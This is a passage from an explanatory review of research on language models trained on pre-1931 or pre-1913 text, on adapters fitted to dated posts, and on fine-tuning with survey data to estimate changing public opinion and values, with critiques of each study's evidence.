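The values themselves can change over several decades. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on English text from before 1931. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Its training text contains 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because US copyright has expired on works up to that date.

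All of this text first appeared on paper, so software had to transcribe it from scans. Conventional software makes many mistakes. A model trained on its output reaches only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%. Newer systems based on language models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into old pages.

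Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same design and computing power. Differences between the two models should therefore come mainly from their training text, so the twin is a useful control for studies of values.

After pretraining, talkie could only continue a text. To make it answer questions, the researchers first trained it on examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. Next, they trained it on feedback from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged its replies to a range of requests. During this stage, talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

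The last two stages brought in modern influence. After training with feedback, an earlier, smaller version of talkie answered in the style of list-based web articles. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern model inevitably affects talkie's behaviour. This may matter more for values than for style. A judge meant to reward helpfulness may also give higher scores to replies that treat women or foreigners as a modern reader would. Talkie could then express views from after 1930 even if its pretraining text contained nothing later.

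Some later documents got into the training data. Modern texts can carry the wrong date, and publishers add new introductions and footnotes to old books. The researchers built a filter to detect phrases that did not belong in text from before 1931, but it missed some. The smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter model can also reproduce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

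### Testing whether a cutoff holds

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) developed a more systematic check for leaks in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913. They tested it and several other historical models on events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025.

One test measures how improbable a model finds the description of an event:

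surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) / length of the description in bytes

A byte is roughly one character of English text. The base version of talkie averages a surprise of 1.14 per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones, and TypewriterLM averages 1.24 and 1.60. Surprise starts to rise shortly before each cutoff, probably because much of the writing about an event appears years later. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, surprise stays fairly flat across the decades.

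The rise shows that most later text is missing, but an average cannot rule out a small number of leaked documents. The researchers therefore also asked the models to explain 1,744 events. Under the more lenient of two scoring rules, an answer counted if it added something correct to the description in the question:

| Share of events recalled | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
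| Talkie, base | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, instruction-tuned on the larger set | 20.3% | 0.6% |

The figures for later events are low partly because the models recall little in general. TypewriterLM's base version recalled 6.1% of the events it could have learned about, so its leak rate of 0.4% is about a fifteenth of its normal recall. That rate represents only about five events, and some of the answers may have been lucky guesses. A score of zero does not prove that the training text contains no later material, because talkie's leak rate was 0.0% under the stricter rule, which also requires the correct year, although its developers had already found leaks.

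Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to library records, which may date every volume in a series by the year the series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* started in 1882, so a later volume that mentions the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 could pass the date filter. The journal of the House of Representatives started in 1789, and its later volumes are likely why an early version of TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

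The researchers tried to keep all modern language out of the instruction-tuning data. They accepted an answer only if its words came from a single historical passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. The researchers then trained TypewriterLM to write questions for many more answers and kept 287,860 pairs that a language model had rated coherent. This method controls vocabulary better than opinion, because modern models still influenced which answers stayed in the training set.

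Values are harder to check for than events. Luo and colleagues warn that their tests may miss social values from after 1913. A congressional document from 1964 may mention a dated law, but it may also contain assumptions about race that developers can't find by searching for a list of events. They could remove every mention of the Civil Rights Act and still leave in other pages with the same assumptions.

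### Predicting talkie's moral verdicts

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used talkie with opinion survey questions to study people's reactions to the model, not its accuracy. They chose eight questions from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey, on topics including married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, spanking, interracial marriage and same-sex relations. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence that called for a moral judgment and a reason.

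The researchers randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talkie or GPT-5.5. After a short conversation with the model, participants predicted how it had completed four of the sentences. They had up to three attempts at each and earned up to 5 points for matching the model's verdict and reason. The average score was 4.27 for talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5. These scores measure how well people could predict a model's answers, not whether the answers matched anyone's opinion in 1930.

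The main outcome was a change in participants' beliefs about the past. At the start, both groups thought that people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. In the talkie group, the average rating of people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while in the GPT-5.5 group it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. This is good evidence that talking to talkie can change someone's view of the past, at least for a few minutes, but not evidence that the new view is more accurate.

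An appendix compares talkie's verdicts with polls. For each of the eight Gallup questions, the researchers took the oldest available result and found that talkie was on the same side in five cases. Coin tosses would match at least five of the eight about 36% of the time. The researchers also give the result without abortion, because the 1962 poll asked about a specific case. That leaves five matches out of seven, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 23% of the time. The researchers did not use these polls to choose questions or answers, so the comparison is fair, but it is too small to show much.

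The comparison also cannot show which period talkie reflects. Gallup first asked these questions between 1936 and 1969, so a mismatch may mean only that opinion had changed since 1930. A match may not identify the period either. Talkie called the death penalty for murder justifiable, but that answer would also fit public opinion in 2024, when only 40% of Americans opposed the death penalty.

Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 questions. This probably overstates how far values in general have moved, because the researchers selected contested moral topics and, for the General Social Survey, started from the questions on which opinion had shifted most. They also had to make GPT-5.5 choose a side, because it had not done so in 94 of 300 trial answers.

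The paper is unclear about which version of talkie gave the verdicts. One appendix describes a model without instruction tuning, but another describes the system in the experiment as instruction-tuned. The difference matters because only the instruction-tuned version learned from Claude's feedback.

### Answering from a particular place and year

The values of a model trained only on text from before a fixed date can lag behind that date, even if no later text slips in. Most of TypewriterLM's training text dates from 1800 to 1900, so a typical page is decades older than the 1913 cutoff. If the model blends what it has learned, its values may be closer to those of 1870 than to those of 1913. A modern model can lag behind the present for the same reason.

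*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer from a more specific standpoint. Its benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, and each question describes a context. In one, the model has to answer as an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 and say how important Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to the rise of Western education in India. The historian's actual answer stresses what Indians had done before Macaulay. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report, which gives Macaulay much of the credit.

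The researchers scored models in two ways. For models with openly available weights, they checked whether the model gave the real historical answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. They also had models write their own answers, which other models then judged for content and style. The first two rows below give the percentage of correct choices, and the last two give content scores out of 100:

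| | Missing text | New passages | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability: talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Probability: talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Writing: talkie, instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Writing: GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The most useful comparison for judging the effect of old data is between talkie and its twin. The models have the same design and computing power, yet talkie was much better at recognising what someone of the period had written. Part of this advantage comes from style, because a model trained on web pages assigns a low probability to an authentic answer in old-fashioned prose. The test therefore shows that old text clearly affects a model, but not how much of that effect concerns values.

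When models had to write answers themselves, GPT-6 Astra did far better than talkie. A classifier dated its answers an average of four years later than requested, compared with almost 13 years for instruction-tuned talkie. On new passages, GPT-6 Astra still scored below 90, the level the scoring sets for the average real historical answer. Underwood and colleagues found that leading models tend to caricature the past, for example by using too many archaic words or making women exaggeratedly pious.

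In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong contexts. Its score for new passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so the model used the contexts. But it kept most of its score, which suggests that a general grasp of the subject and the period was enough for many answers.

A modern model may be better at simulating a Victorian in a classroom conversation, but it cannot replace one trained only on text from before a fixed date in a test that uses old data. GPT-6 Astra's training text covers the century after 1930, so it could be recalling events it appears to predict. *Chronologic* also uses the words of individual writers as its standard, so a model could imitate both the nationalist historian and the colonial official perfectly without having learned how many Indians agreed with either.

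### The missing comparison with polls

Polls are the most obvious way to find out how many people held a view, but Gallup's began only in 1935 and the General Social Survey in 1972. No national poll exists for the final year of the training text of either talkie or TypewriterLM. Copyright makes it hard to train a similar model on text late enough to overlap with the polls. US protection for works published in the 1930s can last 95 years, so the last text from 1935 becomes free to use only in 2031.

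Print is a poor substitute for polls because some people wrote and published far more than others. Yakura and colleagues point out that surviving texts over-represent literate people with ties to institutions and contain less everyday speech. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library. Suppose 60% of authors in 1913 approved of married women taking paid work, but only 30% of the public did. A model that had learned the authors' views perfectly would look decades ahead of public opinion in 1913, even though it was trained only on old text.

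Yakura and colleagues propose training a model on one person's writings up to a certain date and testing it on what that person wrote later. This test doesn't require polls and could show whether the model captures how that person's views developed, but not how common those views were.

Models with cutoffs in the polling era could be compared directly with survey results. Kozlowski and colleagues call for models trained on successive periods, and several such families already exist. Luo and colleagues list Ranke-4B, a historical family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and models for financial research with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024. ProgressGym's century models, covered in a later section, divide time too coarsely for this comparison. The General Social Survey has 13 waves from 2000 to 2024, so researchers could ask each yearly model about marijuana or same-sex relations and compare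 its estimates with the survey from its own year and with later ones.

None of the studies above does this. One difficulty is that the yearly models are small. The largest has 4 billion parameters, less than a third as many as talkie. Models that small may spread their answers almost evenly across the options whatever their cutoff, and researchers would need to rule this out before inferring a date from the results.

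## Updating a model with dated text

Training a finished model further on text from a given date is a cheaper way to tie it to that date than training a new model for every year. The method needs no survey data, so it could in principle keep a model current between survey waves, or in countries that nobody surveys. However, it works only if changes in what people write follow changes in what the population thinks.

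### One adapter for each week

In *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (2025), Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues tried this on British Twitter users at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They collected posts by 21,576 of them from November 2019 to June 2020, about 385,000 a week. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open base model from Meta, separately on each of the 35 weeks.

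Retraining all eight billion parameters 35 times would cost a lot, so the researchers used adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters, and training adjusts only these and leaves the original ones alone. The most common type, LoRA, adds a correction to the matrices (grids of numbers) inside the model. In simplified form:

new matrix = W + B × A

If the original matrix, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. In this study, B would then have 4,096 rows and only 128 columns, and A would have 128 rows and 4,096 columns, so training would adjust only about 1 million numbers. Swapping in the adapter for a different week switches the model to that week.

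The training consisted of predicting the next piece of text in the posts, without any survey answers. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model a question that the polling company YouGov puts to about 2,000 British adults every week: which of 12 words describe how they felt in the past week? They recorded the probability of each answer under each weekly adapter and compared the resulting curves with YouGov's. The paper plots the correlations without listing their values, but they fall into three groups:

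| Mood | Correlation with the survey |
|---|---|
| Happy, sad, scared, frustrated, bored, energetic | Strongly positive |
| Apathetic, inspired, stressed, content, lonely | Weakly positive or negative |
| Optimistic | Strongly negative |

Both the model and the survey show fear peaking when the government announced the first lockdown on 23 March 2020. The model also shows a second peak, absent from the survey, around 1 June, when restrictions eased. TweetNLP, a conventional program that labels the emotion in each tweet, found the same second peak and also showed optimism moving in the opposite direction from the survey. Two methods this different are unlikely to make the same mistakes by chance, so the tweets probably differed from the survey. For example, people may post hopeful messages most often when times are bad.

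A separate experiment supports the method by showing that adapters respond to the mood of their training text. Ahnert and colleagues trained adapters on 1,163 tweets that other researchers had labelled happy or sad, in 11 proportions from all happy to all sad. The probability of the answer "happy" rose almost linearly with the share of happy tweets, although results varied considerably between training runs.

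### The shape of a curve but not its level

A correlation shows whether two curves rise and fall together, but not whether they are at the same level or move by the same amount. If fear rose from 10% to 40% in the survey and from 10% to 12% in the model, the correlation could still be perfect. Ahnert and colleagues acknowledge that the model's preference for one answer over another at any given time depends strongly on its pretraining. The method can provide evidence about the direction and timing of a change, but not about its size or snapshot alignment. A developer could use it to move a model's answers in the right direction and still leave them 15 points away from the public's.

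The significance tests are also too lenient. The researchers shuffled the weeks 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce an equally strong correlation. But mood in one week resembles mood the week before, and two slowly drifting curves often correlate by chance. Shuffling removes the drift, which makes such chance correlations look rarer than they are. The researchers also chose how long to train the adapters after comparing correlations with the survey at different training lengths, which may have raised the correlations slightly.

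Another possible problem is that Llama 3 8B could have learned from later accounts that people were frightened in the first lockdown, since its pretraining text runs to March 2023. Posts that merely mention a lockdown could then prompt it to answer "scared". TweetNLP gave similar results, so this is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The study also covers three political attitudes. The correlation was strong for disapproval of the government, which YouGov measures every week. It was moderate for opinions of Boris Johnson as prime minister and for expectations about the National Health Service, but those two had only nine survey results each for comparison. With nine independent points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 95% level.

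### News outlets and their audiences

In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) used news instead of personal posts. They started from BERT, an older model that fills in missing words and was trained only on Wikipedia and books. They trained each adapter on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR, which averaged about 384 articles.

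The researchers turned each survey question into a sentence with a gap, for example that closing most businesses is "necessary" or "unnecessary". They added up the adapted model's probabilities for a word and its synonyms, then divided the sum by the original model's probability for the word. BERT gave "necessary" a probability of 0.188, so if an adapted model gave the whole group 0.376, the score would be 2. They compared the scores with four Pew surveys from March to June 2020, among people who named the outlet as their main news source. A second test used 24 months of the University of Michigan's survey of consumer confidence:

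| | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19: BERT with news adapters | 0.458 | 0.350 to 0.553 |
| COVID-19: BERT without adapters | 0.274 | 0.151 to 0.388 |
| Consumer confidence: all 22 questions | 0.104 | 0.066 to 0.142 |
| National economy, past | 0.376 | 0.303 to 0.443 |
| National economy, future | 0.264 | 0.206 to 0.319 |
| Own finances, future | 0.129 | 0.055 to 0.201 |
| Own finances, past | −0.265 | −0.380 to −0.141 |

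(The paper prints the last correlation without its minus sign, but the interval shows that it is negative.)

The pattern is plausible, because people learn about the national economy from the news but about their own finances from their bank balance. Part of the weakness may also come from the data, since the Michigan survey did not ask people which news they followed and the researchers inferred it from demographic groups in Pew's data.

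The higher figure for COVID-19 is still poor evidence that the models track change. It pools different questions, outlets and dates, so a model can score well by learning which answers are popular in general. BERT without adapters reached 0.274 even though it was not trained on any text from 2020. When Chu and colleagues used the models' scores to predict the share of people giving each answer, the error was 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than three times the fall in American acceptance of same-sex relations between 2021 and 2024. Their evidence on change over time is mainly an illustration, in which the predicted share of New York Times readers who considered the virus a minor threat fell from about 45% in late January 2020 to about 25% within a few months, in line with the available surveys.

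### Tuning a model to a target year

A model may also have learned recent information without using it. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested this with 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables. Each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 has a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched those that were correct in 2019.

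The researchers then trained the 70-billion-parameter version on 5,000 questions with the answers that were correct in 2022, without mentioning the year. On new questions, its score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9 out of 100, a relative gain of 62%. (The score measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.) Training on answers from random years generally did not have this effect, so the model had learned to prefer recent answers, not just to use the right format. A prompt with the year and five examples did almost as well, at 27.4.

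These results concern facts rather than values. A fact such as who holds an office has one correct answer at a time, and many pages state it, whereas few pages state what percentage of the public approves of something. *Set the Clock* does not show that the same training would update a model's estimates of public opinion, and naming the latest survey year did not reliably help in the forty-country test. Researchers could test this directly by tuning a model on the facts of 2022 and measuring whether its estimates of opinion move towards surveys from that year.

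Zhao and colleagues also found that Llama 2 was easier to align with 2019 than with 2022. They think the pretraining text contained too little about the most recent years. If they are right, tuning alone cannot bring a model fully up to its cutoff, and the model also needs new text about those years.

### Attitudes in novels and period prose

Much of the recent work on further training is about knowledge, including *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026). Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, applied the idea to attitudes. They trained three models separately on bestselling novels from each decade between the 1950s and the 2010s, 593 books in all. The models then completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", and GPT-4 sorted the replies. These are some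 results for Llama 3 70B:

| Share of replies | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO is a woman | 8% | 4% | 8% | 4% | 12% | 12% | 22% |
| Woman's partner is a woman | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 10% | 12% |
| Mathematician is Black | 28% | 26% | 28% | 22% | 28% | 14% | 6% |

Each model gave only 50 replies per sentence, so 8% is four replies and 22% is eleven, a difference of 2.0 standard errors. The rise in female CEOs from 4% to 12% in the 1990s, which the researchers tentatively connect with third-wave feminism, is only 1.5 standard errors.

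The third row shows a deeper problem, because the share of Black mathematicians fell sharply over a period in which surveys recorded a large decline in support for racial discrimination. The jobs held by a novel's characters need not reflect anyone's approval. A male CEO in a book from 1955 may simply be realistic. The bestsellers' writers were also mostly white, and more of them were men than women. Madhusudan and colleagues did not compare the models with surveys, and they present the method mainly as a way to generate hypotheses.

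Further training may also change a model's style more than its assumptions. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini on prose from 1905 to 1914. A program that estimates when a text was written dated the output to about the right period. The researchers then tested experts with passages on topics that people understood differently at the time. Each question had four possible answers, only one of them genuine. The experts picked the real passage 56% of the time and the trained model's answer 30% of the time. A model updated with this year's posts might likewise sound current but keep older assumptions.

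### Whether text follows opinion

A constant difference between people who post online and the rest of the public would barely distort a measured trend. If Twitter users were always ten points more liberal than everyone else, their posts could still show the right change. The trend becomes distorted when people become more or less willing to write.

If half the public approves of something and one person in ten on each side posts about it once, half the posts are approving. Suppose that some years later approval has risen to 60%, but the remaining opponents are alarmed and post twice as often. Every 100 people now write 6 approving posts and 8 disapproving ones, so only 43% of posts are approving. Public approval has risen by 10 points, while the share of approving posts has fallen by 7. Once nearly everyone agrees, people may stop writing about the subject.

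Social media posts can also differ from what their writers privately believe. Participants in *Silence and Noise* (2026) reported this gap and a tendency to conform, and about 29% said they amplify their real opinions.

A well-known correlation between tweets and surveys did not last. In 2010, O'Connor and colleagues reported that the tone of tweets containing the word "jobs" correlated at 0.79 with Gallup's index of economic confidence. Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues extended the comparison to 2014 in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*. Before 2012, the tone of the tweets correlated at 0.84 with people's expectations for the national economy, but after that the correlation was small and negative.

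The researchers tried to recover the match by separating tweets about employment from those about Steve Jobs and other irrelevant subjects, measuring tone with newer software, and using a statistic less sensitive to outliers, but none of this helped. The result also depended on how many days they averaged over and how far they shifted one series against the other. Conrad and colleagues found no evidence that the original match was more than chance, even though it had lasted for about four years. The weekly adapters have a record of eight months, but they follow a fixed group of users, so new arrivals on the platform cannot change the result.

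### Text written by models

Language models write a growing share of new text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026, and in more than a third of those published after ChatGPT's release. Their detection software flagged only about 1% of .com pages in 2021, so false positives probably explain little of the result. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* describes a similar estimate of 35% for new websites by mid-2025, and reports that AI-written text is more cheerful. An adapter that infers the public's mood from such pages could therefore overestimate how cheerful people are.

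New text can misrepresent current values if language models that reflect older opinions wrote some of it. If approval of a practice has risen from 50% to 60%, but a third of new text comes from models that still reflect the old level, the text as a whole shows 56.7% approval, which misses a third of the change. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that the estimated probability of AI authorship rises sharply for recent years in standard pretraining collections. The estimate is much lower for .gov and .edu pages, at around 1%, but their text comes mostly from institutions.

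Restricting the training data to reliably dated pages creates a further bias. Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only about 10% to 15% of the pages it sampled. News articles and social media posts are easier to date, but a small number of professionals write the news, and posts come from the people most willing to share their views.

### From weeks to decades

Even a perfect match with weekly moods would be little evidence that a model can track changes in values. American support for legal marijuana rose 20 points between 2010 and 2024, which is fast for a value but averages only about 1 point every 35 weeks. A weekly survey of 2,000 people has a standard error of about 1.1 points near 50%, so the survey in the British study would hardly have detected such a change, and the study could not have shown whether its adapters track one. Fear of the virus, by contrast,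 jumped within days, and people wrote about it directly.

Over decades, a high correlation is too easy to obtain. Acceptance of same-sex relations and the number of internet users both rose strongly between 1990 and 2021, so they correlate closely even though neither measures the other. Over a long series of posts, users also age, leave or switch platforms, so a new sample of users may differ from the old one in ways unrelated to any change of opinion.

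A convincing test would use attitudes that moved in different directions. In the General Social Survey, support for legal marijuana rose after 2010, social trust fell, and acceptance of same-sex relations rose and then declined. If adapters trained on each year's posts from the same people reproduced all three patterns, general drift in the language or the platform could not easily explain the result.

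## Updating a model with survey results

Survey results measure opinion directly, so a developer who has them does not need to infer opinion from what people post. The developer can train a model on the results or let the model look them up when it answers. In an earlier experiment, adding five real results to the prompt modestly improved estimates, and training can use thousands. With either method, the model receives figures that were current when people gave their answers. Neither of the two main training studies tests whether the model also follows later changes.

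### Three kinds of missing answers

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, aimed to fill gaps in the General Social Survey, which asks most of its questions in only one or two waves. The latest version of their paper uses 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions from 1972 to 2021. They reduced every answer to yes or no, so "agree" and "strongly agree" both count as yes.

The model represents each question, person and survey year with 50 numbers. Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, processes the question's wording, and an added layer condenses the output into the question's 50 numbers. The numbers for people and years start out random. Training leaves Alpaca-7B unchanged but adjusts these numbers until the model predicts the known answers well, so people who answer alike end up with similar numbers.

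Several layers then combine the three sets of numbers. Each layer calculates

new x = x₀ ⊙ (W × x + b) + x

Here x₀ contains the original 150 numbers, x is the output of the previous layer, W and b are values that training adjusts, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The multiplication lets one factor change the effect of another, so being conservative can matter more for a question about vaccines in 2021 than in 2010. The final output is the probability that this person says yes, and a weighted average over everyone in a wave gives the national figure.

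Kim and Lee hid about a tenth of the data at a time and had the model predict it. In one test they hid scattered answers, as if some people had skipped a question. In another they hid a question for a whole year, and in a third they hid it for every year:

| What the model had to predict | AUC | National figures within 3 points | National figures within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped answers | 0.868 | 74.0% | 91.9% |
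| A question not asked that year | 0.862 | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| A question never asked | 0.701 | 10.8% | 17.5% |

The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen yes above a randomly chosen no, so guessing scores 0.5. For missing years, some of the paper's other comparisons give an AUC of 0.829 instead of 0.862. Part of the score comes from learning which questions most people agree with. When Kim and Lee randomly shuffled the numbers for people, the AUC for missing years was still 0.720.

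The national figures matter more for keeping a model current, but Kim and Lee's model predicted them poorly on new questions, missing by over 5 points more than four times out of five. Prompting a larger model did not solve this. On the 2018 data, GPT-4o got 64% of answers right when given each person's background and ten of their other answers, chosen at random. Kim and Lee's model got 67% right on questions it had never trained on.

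### Filling in support for same-sex marriage

Seven waves of the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2018 included a question on whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry. The model used those answers, along with earlier respondents' answers on other subjects, to estimate support back to 1972. Kim and Lee compared these estimates with polls by other organisations from 1992 to 2015, mostly from years when the survey did not include the question. The polls show the same gradual rise.

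This supports the general shape of the curve more than its exact level. Across all the questions Kim and Lee could match with outside polls, the model's estimates for years without a General Social Survey result differed from those polls by 12.0 points on average. The survey's own results differed by almost as much, 11.2 points, so such polls cannot reveal an error of a few points. The comparison includes no polls on marriage from before 1992.

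The model may also have had help from a nearly identical question, asked in other waves of the survey, which says that couples "should have" the right to marry. Kim and Lee tested for this kind of help by removing up to 50 of the questions whose answers correlate most closely with those on same-sex marriage, and accuracy barely fell. But their list doesn't include the "should" version. The two versions never appeared in the same wave, so nobody answered both and no correlation could be calculated. The closest question therefore seems to have stayed in the training data.

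### Why filling a gap is not forecasting

Opinion is easier to estimate for a year between two surveys than for a year after the last one, because the later survey already reflects any change in the trend. Extending the 2018–2021 trend in acceptance of same-sex relations to 2024 missed the actual figure by 12 points. If only the 2022 figure were missing, a straight line from 62.1% in 2021 to 54.7% in 2024 would put it at 59.6%, an error of 1.6 points.

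Kim and Lee report an average error of 3.4 points for years between known results, 4.6 points for years before the earliest one and 4.9 points for years after the latest one. They call the last case forecasting, but they hid only individual questions in individual years and left in most of the other answers that the same people gave in those years. To estimate views on marriage in 2018, the model could use what the same people said in 2018 about same-sex relations, abortion and religion. Any shift in opinion by then would already have been in the training data.

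For a future wave, the model has no numbers for the year, because it has not trained on it, or for the respondents, because nobody has interviewed them. A forecaster would have to guess these numbers, for instance by assuming that the next wave will resemble the last. The low errors are therefore no evidence that the model would have predicted the fall in 2024.

The method can still estimate, up to the latest wave, how people would answer a question the survey has dropped. The General Social Survey last asked about busing Black and white children between school districts in 1996. The model's estimate for 2019 was close to the result of a Gallup poll from that year. One poll is limited evidence, but estimates like this could provide reasonably current results for a dropped question as long as the survey covers related subjects.

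Such a model is hardly necessary for questions with a long record. A simple trend fitted to each question's known results had an average error of about 3.3 points, compared with 3.8 for the model. The model was more accurate on questions with only two known years (4.7 points compared with 5.5), and it also works for questions with only one known year, which is too few to fit a trend.

### Training on whole distributions

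Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained the language model itself. They used small adapters, like the experiments with dated posts, but trained them on survey percentages. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups such as Southerners, Democrats and people on low incomes. The prompt names a group and a question, and training reduces this quantity:

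loss = sum over all answers of p × ln(p / q)

In the formula, p is the share of the group that gave an answer and q is the model's probability for it. If 60% of a group said yes and the model gives yes a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31. The loss is zero when the model's probability for yes is also 60%. Training only on the most common answer would instead push that probability towards 100%. With Llama-2-7B, this method left an average distance of 0.163 from the survey results, compared with 0.106 for training on the full percentages.

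The researchers tested the models on about 500 OpinionQA questions that they had kept out of the training data, and on 133 questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs:

| Average distance from the survey | OpinionQA | General Social Survey 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all answers | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B before training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B after training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
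| Llama-3-70B before training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Real respondents, resampled | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Llama-2-7B's predictions were hardly better than an equal split across the answer options before training and much better afterwards, so spreading answers evenly cannot explain the gain. The abstract gives error reductions of up to 46% against the best alternative, but the figures in the paper's main results work out to reductions of 32 to 42%. Training also helped with groups that SubPOP does not include. For four age groups, it closed about 45% of the gap between Llama-2-7B's original answers and the resampled respondents.

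Neither test set is newer than the training data. Pew numbers its survey waves in order, and the training questions come from waves 61 to 132, which run into 2023. Twelve of the 14 OpinionQA waves are older than wave 61, and the other two (82 and 92) fall inside the training period. The General Social Survey interviews date from 2022. The experiment therefore shows that the training carries over to new topics and to another organisation's questions, but does not test whether it carries over to later surveys.

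Much of the benefit may have little to do with how recent the data are. Training on newer surveys brought the models closer to the results of older surveys, which learning more recent opinions alone would not do. The models more likely learned how widely people disagree and how groups differ. The example prompts also name no year, so if answers to a question changed over the years the training surveys cover, a model would probably learn a blend of the old and new answers.

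Suh and colleagues list changing opinions among the open questions. This would be easy to test, because Pew runs about 20 surveys a year. Researchers could train one copy of a model on surveys up to 2021 and another on the same number of questions from 2022 and 2023, then compare both copies' predictions with results from 2024. If the copy trained on newer surveys were no more accurate, the age of the surveys would matter little.

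### Whether new survey answers change conduct

A model could give current answers to survey questions and still act on old assumptions. Nie, Mai and colleagues tested how much training on survey answers affects a model's behavior on other tasks (*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, 2025). They wrote 594 statements about ten basic values, such as achievement, security and conformity, and had three small open models rate each statement from 1 to 6. For each value, they trained a copy of each model to rate that value's statements 1 and keep its original ratings for the rest. On new statements, ratings for the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings for the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6.

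Next, the researchers gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had marked which verdict would fit someone who cares a lot about the value and which would fit someone who cares little. The score is the rise in probability of the "cares little" verdict plus the fall in probability of the "cares a lot" verdict, with half credit for the remaining verdict. If 10 percentage points move from the "cares a lot" verdict to the "cares little" verdict, the score is 20.

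| Score after lowering a value | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Average of seven values | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

Survey training can therefore affect conduct, but unevenly. LLaMA's average is equivalent to a shift of about 5 percentage points from one verdict to its opposite, after its ratings had dropped by almost half the scale. Raising a value to 6 had a much weaker effect, with average scores of 0.6 to 3.6 in the intended direction, perhaps because most ratings were already high. In text-based games that reward achievements, lowering the achievement value reduced all three models' scores, while lowering the power value had mixed results.

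The wording of the statements also affected the scores. Most statements about conformity describe restraint, such as following rules. When GPT-4o rewrote them as active behaviour, the score for conformity became positive in all three models. Rewriting active statements about universalism (concern for all people and for nature) as restraint lowered Qwen's score from 14.6 to −11.8.

Nie and colleagues chose extreme ratings as targets rather than measured changes in opinion. Public opinion usually moves by a few percentage points between survey waves, and their results do not show whether training on such a small difference would change a model's behavior.

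### Looking up norms when answering

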